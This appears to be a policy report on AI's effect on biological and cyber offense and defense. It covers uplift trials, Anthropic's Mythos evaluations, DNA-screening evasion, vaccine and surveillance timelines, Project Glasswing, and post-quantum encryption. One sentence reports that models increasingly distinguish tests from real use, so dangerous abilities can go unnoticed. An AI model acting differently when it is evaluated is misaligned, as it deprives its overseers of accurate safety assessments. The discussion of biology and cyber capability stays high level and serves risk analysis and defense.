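In the laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

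The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

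The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Its design assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether a novice could set one up.

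The contrast between the two studies suggests that AI helps far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reaches the same conclusion.

Planning an attack falls somewhere between the two. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write hypothetical plans, 139 of them for a biological attack. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, found no material uplift in biology, where the effect was the smallest of the four kinds of weapon they studied. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one, so a smaller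 benefit would not have counted.

A large gain in laboratory skill would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial to a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling would follow if about a quarter of today's risk depended on novices' skill and grew fivefold, while the rest, such as accidents and state programs, stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

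### Trained biologists and new designs

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online response to the laboratory trial, argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. Experts can already do the work that most of the novices failed to do, and they are more likely to notice when an AI model is wrong.

In April 2026 Anthropic published tests of how much its Claude Mythos Preview model helped biologists with PhDs but no weapons background. In one test, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology task. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the protocol fail. The 12 people using the new model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two. In a separate exercise, 10 biologists used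 the new model to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the model's abilities could give a malicious person help available nowhere else.

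By September Anthropic was treating its next model, Mythos 5.1, as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as a cautious assumption, made because it is hard to be certain. Biology experts typically said the model saved them meaningful time, but none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. It produced few new ideas and overstated how well its plans would work until someone challenged them.

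*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably can't replace the rarest experts. But it objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no outside check of it.

Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on genetic or protein sequences, raise a different concern. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such tools to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Although these viruses are among the simplest known, and the team had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data, the result showed that AI can design a complete working virus.

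That same month RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an assessment of 57 leading design tools. They put 13 in their category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download.

These tools have mostly been useful to people who already understand the biology. That may change as general-purpose AI agents learn to operate them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that agents could coordinate several tools across a whole project, including automated laboratory work. General-purpose models are also becoming good at biological design themselves. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match the leading experts on an RNA sequence design test that 57 human specialists had taken.

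Much of this evidence concerns models that developers have already replaced.

| Test | Models tested | Newer models since? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Several generations |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models from the same three companies | Several generations |
| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model before its release | Unknown |
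| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* |

The results for novices in the laboratory are therefore the most out of date. Reflection, an American AI company, is in the early stages of laboratory trials that may provide newer results. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a small trial on paper comparing its new model with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether releasing its model would add to the danger, but the trial was too small to give a statistically significant answer.

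Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release even with more testing.

### A measured round of attack and repair

Companies use software to screen DNA orders, and this screening is one of the main barriers to turning a digital design into a physical agent. In October 2025, a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers found that the software missed some dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them.

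The researchers started the project in 2023 and told the software's developers about the problem before publishing. Finding the weakness, developing a fix and distributing it took about ten months. With the fix, the software caught on average 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

This is an unusually clear case of biodefense keeping pace, since ten months would fit within the 12-month adaptation buffer used earlier in the timing test. But the case was favorable because researchers on the defenders' side found the weakness first, the repair was mostly software, and only a few developers had to make it. The team never made any of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

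The fix doesn't help at companies that don't screen their orders. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the United States require screening of both customers and sequences. It also recommends software that judges what a sequence would do, rather than only how closely it resembles a known one. Checking customers would help catch orders the software misses, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the sequence.

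### Where AI speeds up the defenses

AI is also improving defenses against biological attacks, but most of them still need physical work that it can't do much to speed up.

| Defense | Stage reached | Slowest remaining step | Does AI shorten that step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for a new virus | Best case so far is under a year | Human trials and production | Slightly |
| AI-designed antibodies | Good candidates in the laboratory | Human trials and production | Slightly |
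| Metagenomic surveillance | Pilot networks | Wide coverage, and a decision to act | Partly |
| Respirators | On sale for decades | Buying and distributing them | Hardly |
| Air filtration | On sale for decades | Installing it in buildings | Hardly |
| Far-UVC light | On sale, little used | Evidence from real buildings, then installation | Hardly |

The 100 Days Mission is the best-known plan for faster vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development, proposed it in 2021. The goal is to have a vaccine ready for its first authorization and for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Britain was the first to authorize a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

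Moderna's vaccine, which the FDA authorized 16 days later, shows where the time went.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making the first doses and starting a human trial | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for the large one | 133 |
| The large trial, up to the application | 126 |
| FDA review | 18 |
| **Total** | **342** |

An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. If AI had also halved the time for making the first doses and for the FDA's review, the total would still have been about 300 days. CEPI therefore wants to do much of the work before an outbreak, by testing prototype vaccines against related viruses, keeping factories ready and agreeing with regulators on the evidence they will need.

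AI can contribute more to that preparation. Moderna designed its vaccine in only two days because scientists had spent years learning which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should copy, and in what shape. AI models that predict protein structures could shorten that research for less familiar virus families. Even if the first doses were authorized within 100 days, though, vaccinating most of a population would take many more months.

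Antibodies can protect people within hours because the body doesn't have to learn to make them. In 2025 the American company Chai Discovery reported that it had used an AI model to find antibodies for half of 52 target proteins, testing at most 20 designs for each. Older methods can involve screening millions of candidates. But an antibody that attaches to its target may not work in people, and making enough of it requires large tanks of living cells.

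COVID-19 also provides a benchmark for antibody development. In 2020 Eli Lilly and AbCellera took an antibody from a recovered patient's blood and began human trials about three months later. The FDA authorized it that November but withdrew authorization for using it alone the following April, because new variants resisted it. AI could help companies redesign such a drug as the virus changes, but a new version would still need a new production run.

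### Finding an outbreak sooner

Metagenomic surveillance means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or swabs from travelers. Unlike BioWatch, it doesn't depend on a list of known agents. SecureBio and its partners sequence wastewater from several American cities, but no country has a metagenomic network that covers most of its population.

A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up a tiny part of the genetic material there. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one genetic fragment in 100 million comes from the virus. Sequencing a billion fragments would find about ten from the virus. To find ten when only one person in 10,000 is infected, the laboratory would have to sequence ten billion. If the outbreak doubles every three days, the extra sequencing gives about ten more days of warning. Whether that is worth ten times the sequencing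 depends on what officials would do with the extra time.

AI can detect unfamiliar sequences and signs of engineering faster than people can, but it has no samples to analyze from towns outside the network. Officials may also want confirmation before they close airports or schools, and the BioWatch false alarms gave them good reason to be careful.

The Harvard report recommends a national monitoring system with legal requirements for coverage and detection speed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose a trust fund with several years of money, matching grants for states, and payments that begin automatically in an emergency. Automatic payments would shorten the timing test's funding stage, a stage that AI does little to speed up.

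### Respirators and cleaner air

A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles. Reusable rubber respirators can last for years if users replace the filters. If they cost $40 each, buying them for ten million essential workers would cost $400 million, less than half of the Strategic National Stockpile's annual budget. Workers would also need to have a respirator in the right size, know how to wear it and keep it on.

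Cleaning the air with filters or far-UVC lamps requires less effort from the public but more from building owners. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds, far-UVC lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98%. Evidence that such lamps prevent infections in ordinary buildings is much weaker. A trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison. People catch infections in many places, so treating only some rooms may not help much. Researchers are still studying the effects of long-term exposure to far-UVC and of the ozone the lamps produce.

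Installation would be slow even with perfect evidence. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so equipping 2,000 a day would take about eight years. AI could help choose which buildings to equip first, and hospitals, airports and crowded workplaces would be obvious candidates.

These measures are much more useful in combination. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Cleaner air that halves transmission would lower that number to 1.5, and respirators that cut transmission by 40% would lower it to 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing with either measure alone. With both, the number would be 0.9 (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak would shrink. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 5,800 new cases with cleaner air alone, but about 35 with both.

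This resembles the defensive saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe in software. It applies only to diseases that spread from person to person through the air. Respirators and filters would still protect people from a cloud of anthrax spores, but they would not break a chain of infection, because anthrax does not spread that way.

They can also give vaccine developers time. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days would reach about 100 million cases in 100 days if nothing slowed it. If it doubled every ten days instead, it would reach about 100,000. A vaccine that met CEPI's target would be far more useful in the second situation.

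### Applying the timing test

To see how much AI helps, it is useful to separate analysis and design from everything else, such as funding, trials, manufacturing and installation. If AI makes analysis and design *s* times as fast, the total becomes:

time with AI = (analysis and design) / *s* + everything else

The table assumes *s* is five. The totals for the screening fix and the respirators match the figures given earlier, and the other numbers are guesses.

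| Defense (illustrative months) | Analysis and design | Everything else | Total | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for DNA screening | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Respirator stockpile | 3 | 15 | 18 | 15.6 |
| National metagenomic network | 6 | 24 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Prototype vaccines for major virus families | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40.8 |
| Clean air in the busiest buildings | 6 | 60 | 66 | 61.2 |

Only the screening fix arrives within a 12-month buffer, and it would do so without AI. The other four would miss it even if AI were infinitely fast, because the steps AI doesn't speed up take more than a year on their own. The respirators come closest, and with AI's help they would take 9.6 months if a government had already set the money aside.

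It isn't clear when the buffer began. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because trials had found that it gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, as Zhang and colleagues note. If the buffer began then and lasted 12 months, it ended in May 2026, five months before Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab. If it began with Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, it would end in June 2027. A government starting in December 2026 would then have about six months, which is long enough only for the screening fix in the table.

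This test treats the risk as arriving all at once, but the risk will probably grow over several years, so a defense that misses the deadline can still prevent later attacks or make them less harmful. The test is more useful for deciding which defenses to start first.

### Does offense gain more?

RAND researchers led by Casey Aveggio concluded in a 2025 report that biology currently favors the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about the report. AI could make this worse because it speeds up design, which is cheap, more than it speeds up the physical work of protecting a population. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, with one agent, while the defender has to protect many people against many agents.

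But attackers also have physical work to do, so the formula above applies to them too. Suppose an attack takes 24 months to prepare. If learning and planning take 18 of those months, making them five times faster reduces the total to 9.6 months. If they take only six, the total falls only to 19.2 months. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about which of these cases is more realistic.

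The laboratory trial supports the second case for novices, who struggled even when they had the equipment and materials. It is much less reassuring about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills, and one such scientist could be enough for an attack. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, a trained scientist sent the 2001 letters. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skills by doing some of the work, which is one reason the Harvard report recommends that biosafety rules cover laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

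Defenders also have better access to AI. Vetted researchers can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions than the public faces, and they can check its suggestions with colleagues, run proper trials and publish what they learn. Anthropic found that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others repeated them in their own work. Legitimate laboratories have more of that expertise than almost any terrorist group.

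In one of the company's exercises, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, used AI to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists knew plant diseases well and three did not, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The results suggest that AI could ease a shortage of specialists in an emergency, although nobody had to carry out the plans.

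The defenders' lead in AI may be short, because developers of freely downloadable models are only months behind. Safeguards can also hinder defensive research, since a vaccine developer and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic is trying to widen researchers' access for this reason, but every exception gives attackers another possible way to get around the safeguards.

A more durable advantage is that defenders can act before an attack. An air filter installed in 2027 will work against a virus designed in 2035, even if the filter's owner knows nothing about the virus. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that enough preparation of this kind would also deter attackers by making them doubt they would succeed. The history of biological weapons offers little evidence for such deterrence, but the filter would still protect people if deterrence failed.

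RAND returned to the subject in August 2026 with a report on defense in depth, which means using several imperfect barriers together. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report proposes nine strategies and describes the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health agencies and AI companies develop suitable safeguards. If an AI company's safeguards, DNA screening and the police each stopped half of all attempts, and their failures were independent, one in eight attempts would get past all three. More would get through if an AI model helped someone evade all three, but clean air and respirators would work just as well however the attacker had got past the other barriers.

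## Can funded cyber defense keep up with AI-enabled attacks?

Cyber defense avoids most of the delays that hold up a vaccine. Programmers can test a software fix in hours, copying it costs almost nothing, and the developer can send it to every user the same day. Most fixes need no regulator's approval and no factory.

Attackers avoid physical work too, since, as Murphy and Stone point out, someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. AI companies also have a commercial reason to train models that understand code well, and both attackers and defenders can use such models to find flaws. AI therefore speeds up both attack and defense far more than it does in biology. But defenders still have to get people to install the fix, and AI does little to shorten that step.

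### From discovery to installation

A fix has to go through five steps before it protects anyone:

1. Someone finds the flaw. A researcher at the security company Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a review that used to take several people six months.
2. Someone checks that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months and had time to check about 6,000.
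3. The finder tells the software's maintainers. By convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a fix. This took two weeks on average for serious flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.
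5. Users install it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* put the median at 32 days for flaws in firewalls and similar devices. Organizations fully fixed only 54% of these flaws during the year.

At these speeds, writing and installing a fix would take 46 days. It would still take 32 days if AI wrote the fix instantly. Checking flaws is also a serious bottleneck. At about 1,000 a month, Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years to check the other 23,000, even if the company stopped looking for more.

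Releasing a fix also starts a race. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the developer repaired, and attack anyone still using the old version. A user's exposure after the release is:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days to build an attack

If the result is negative, the user was never exposed. The best-known example of exposure is WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows eight weeks earlier.

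### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage teams to build systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs so they could score the results. In the final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43 (61%), averaging 45 minutes per fix.

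DARPA also published higher rates, 86% found and 68% fixed, which match the same results divided by the contest's 63 challenges instead of its 70 flaws. By that measure, the systems had improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when the rates were 37% and 25%.

The systems did less well on flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18 and, according to CyberScoop, fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. This gap is important because the core of most operating systems and the software in much industrial equipment are written in C.

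DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. It counted each successful result, such as a proof that a flaw was real, as a task, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The final round cost $359,000 to run, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. This is still cheap. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* notes that companies pay outsiders bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws. But the running cost excludes the prizes and the two years the teams spent building their systems.

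DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, and the rest of the money went unclaimed.

Getting infrastructure companies to use the systems has been harder, even though the finalists' tools are open source and cheap to run. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organizations when Cybersecurity Dive published its report. Some companies didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Many also run customized machines on which fixes are hard to test or install. The best result so far is in medical devices, where the second-place team, Trail of Bits, has worked with the US health department, hospitals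 and their suppliers to fix many flaws.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access so they could repair important software before others had similar models. Toner had suggested this use of the adaptation buffer.

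In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic surveyed some of the partners and counted at least 129,000 flaws that they had verified from April through July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The partners may not have fixed all of these flaws.

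Progress was much slower in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic replied that the 90-day window had only just begun, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The next table shows what happened afterward.

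| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2026 | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed fixes | 97 | 202 | 217 |

The figures for September and November come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and its count of fixes relies on Anthropic's public ledger, which is incomplete. In September the ledger showed 202 fixes, while another Anthropic page listed 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck also attributes 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such an entry along with a fix. Even 442 fixes would be only 1.2% of the November total.

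But many of the 37,966 findings may not need an urgent fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not security flaws, and rated another six low in severity. So the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but volunteers have to spend time sorting through it.

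Two similar estimates from June suggest how long defenders had to fix flaws before other models caught up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research group Epoch AI, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. By early November, seven months after the April launch, the ledger showed 217 fixes. Anthropic had also released a model of the same class to the public in June, though its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

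Companies that own their code and employ people to maintain it seem to have used the time well. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on a public model. Anthropic says they patched faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. Open-source volunteers received many more reports but little extra time to handle them.

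It is hard to tell how much danger Glasswing prevented. By November, attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws VulnCheck counted. This could mean that the fixes arrived in time or that the flaws were never much use to attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic withholding details and doubted that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withheld the details because attackers could use them against people who hadn't installed the fixes, but withholding them also makes the program hard for outsiders to judge.

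Anthropic has since tried to give more defenders access without helping attackers, creating three levels of access for vetted users in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test with 50 cyber tasks. At the most restricted level, meant for purely defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46 of them. At the next level, for organizations that also test systems by attacking them with permission, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. An organization given too restrictive a level could find the model nearly useless for some legitimate work.

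### Repairing and replacing old code

Two proposals in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* would use AI to repair widely used code on a large scale. Operation Patchlight would have defenders use advanced AI to find and patch flaws before attackers can benefit from the same technology. Glasswing has since tried a similar approach, and its results suggest that such a program would need to pay for both AI and people to check reports and review fixes.

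The Great Refactor proposes a $100 million organization that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030, to remove a whole class of flaws. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write parts of a computer's memory that they shouldn't, which often lets an attacker take control. Microsoft has traced about 70% of its serious flaws to such mistakes, and Google has found about the same share in its Chrome browser. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

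That is about $1 per line, whereas searching code in the final of DARPA's challenge cost less than one cent per line. The extra cost could be worthwhile, because a translated program stays protected against this kind of flaw, while a search has to be repeated whenever the code changes or the models improve.

Google's experience with Android supports the cheaper approach of writing most new code in safer languages and leaving most old code alone. As Google did this, the share of Android's flaws caused by memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google attributed the drop to old code getting safer as people find and fix its flaws, which leaves most of the danger in new code. This weakens the case for translating all old code. But AI may have made old code riskier since then, because models can now find flaws that people had missed for decades. Translation would be most useful for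 old programs that handle data from strangers and that nobody has time to keep repairing.

AI-written code can also contain new mistakes, so a translated program needs thorough testing. The security company Veracode found that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, according to The Hacker News. The program's maintainers also have to be willing to learn the new language. If they aren't, there will be two versions, and most users may stay with the old one.

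### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were mostly using AI to exploit known weaknesses, while defenders were looking for unknown flaws. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency had seen attackers using software designed to test a client's defenses, in which AI agents search a network, try to break in and learn from failed attempts. The attackers ran it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The most common of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

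The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that following good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Typical examples are a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between two programs. These mistakes might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find them in minutes. The current tools also generate a lot of noticeable network activity, so defenders who monitor it can detect them easily.

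This is encouraging because it means existing defenses work against the new attacks. But it applies only to attacks the NCSC knows about, and the agency is most likely to know about noisy ones. It warned that future tools may be stealthier. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

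Figures from Japan suggest a much sharper rise. Nippon.com's November 2026 article *Double Trouble* reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had grown about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. Also, one attack on a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

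On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled attacks had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. In November, the NCSC had predicted similar attacks. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed.

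Attackers may soon no longer have to rely on old weaknesses. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the warning followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw in the exercise. The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

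### Why average exposure can rise

Many organizations are far from installing fixes within hours. In the survey Murphy and Stone cite, a low share of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

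Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect can be fairly rational, because most of these trailing-edge organizations were not worth attacking. An attacker's expected profit is:

chance of success × payoff − cost of the attack

Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, or $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $3,000 of a skilled hacker's time, a criminal looking for profit won't attempt it. If an AI agent can do the work for $100, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defenses are no worse than before.

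Skilled hackers have also been scarce, partly because legitimate software jobs pay well for the same skills. AI relieves this shortage, and it may weaken the threat of arrest, since investigators often identify attackers by personal habits, such as how they write code or which tools they reuse.

The table combines this argument with the exposure formula. It assumes that attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack and now need two. It also assumes that the leading organizations use AI to install fixes faster, while the others install them at the same speed as before.

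| Organizations (illustrative) | Share | Days to install, before and after | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 20% | 35, then 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Trailing-edge | 80% | 60 throughout | 30 | 58 |
| **Average** | | | **25** | **46** |

The leading organizations eliminate their exposure, but the average almost doubles. AI could offset this increase if developers used it to remove flaws before releasing their software. In this example, removing 46% of flaws would return total exposure to its original level. More checking of existing software could temporarily increase exposure, because each fix gives slow customers another update to install. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

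Better defense at leading organizations helps others in some ways. Browsers and phones usually update themselves, and a company that rents its email system from a large provider gets that provider's fixes without doing anything. Murphy and Stone acknowledge this but note that these customers often also run their own software and equipment. A water utility with a 20-year-old control system may have no fix to install, or may have to shut down a pump to install one.

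The damage also spreads to people who had no say in the organization's security. If thieves steal customer records, the customers bear much of the cost, and the company is rarely liable for it. According to Murphy and Stone, companies tend to increase their security budgets sharply only after an attack. The same private underinvestment led governments to pay for biodefense, but cyber defense usually lacks staff time rather than a new technology. Of Britain's new cyber funding, the £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities targets this problem most directly.

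### Replacing encryption before it fails

Governments started one large cyber defense long before the threat arrived. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open competition for encryption methods that would resist one. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

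The early start gave researchers time to find insecure candidates. In 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced a method called SIKE to another round of review, two Belgian researchers published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. If companies had adopted SIKE in a hurry, they would have had to replace it. NIST also avoided relying on one kind of mathematics. Two of its three 2024 standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, for digital signatures, uses a different method, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that doesn't depend on lattices either.

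Adopting the standards will probably take longer than developing them did. Development took eight years, and in 2022 the US government set a target of completing most of the switch by 2035, 11 years after the standards came out. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion, not counting national security systems.

Waiting is risky because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. Messages are in danger if:

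years they must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the encryption fails

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes 11 years, and the old encryption fails in 15. Messages sent between years five and 11 will become readable before their ten years are up. The government can't correct this later, because new encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied.

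Some of the switch has been fast. By October 2025, more than half of human web traffic to sites behind Cloudflare, a large network company, had post-quantum protection against this kind of spying. Browser makers and network companies had added it through ordinary updates, so most users didn't have to do anything. Payment terminals, factory controls and satellites are much harder to switch, because their owners may have to find every place the equipment uses encryption, and sometimes replace the equipment.

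AI made the last term in the formula less certain in late 2026. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography based on results from an internal Claude model, with computer-checked proofs. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth gives a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep switching. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

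That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber agency confirmed that these discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's December 2026 article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. NIST had started work on new standards in 2016, so officials could tell organizations to adopt standards that already existed. If NIST had started when the warning came and needed the same eight years, the first standards would have arrived in late 2034.

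## Which ways of paying for defense have worked better?

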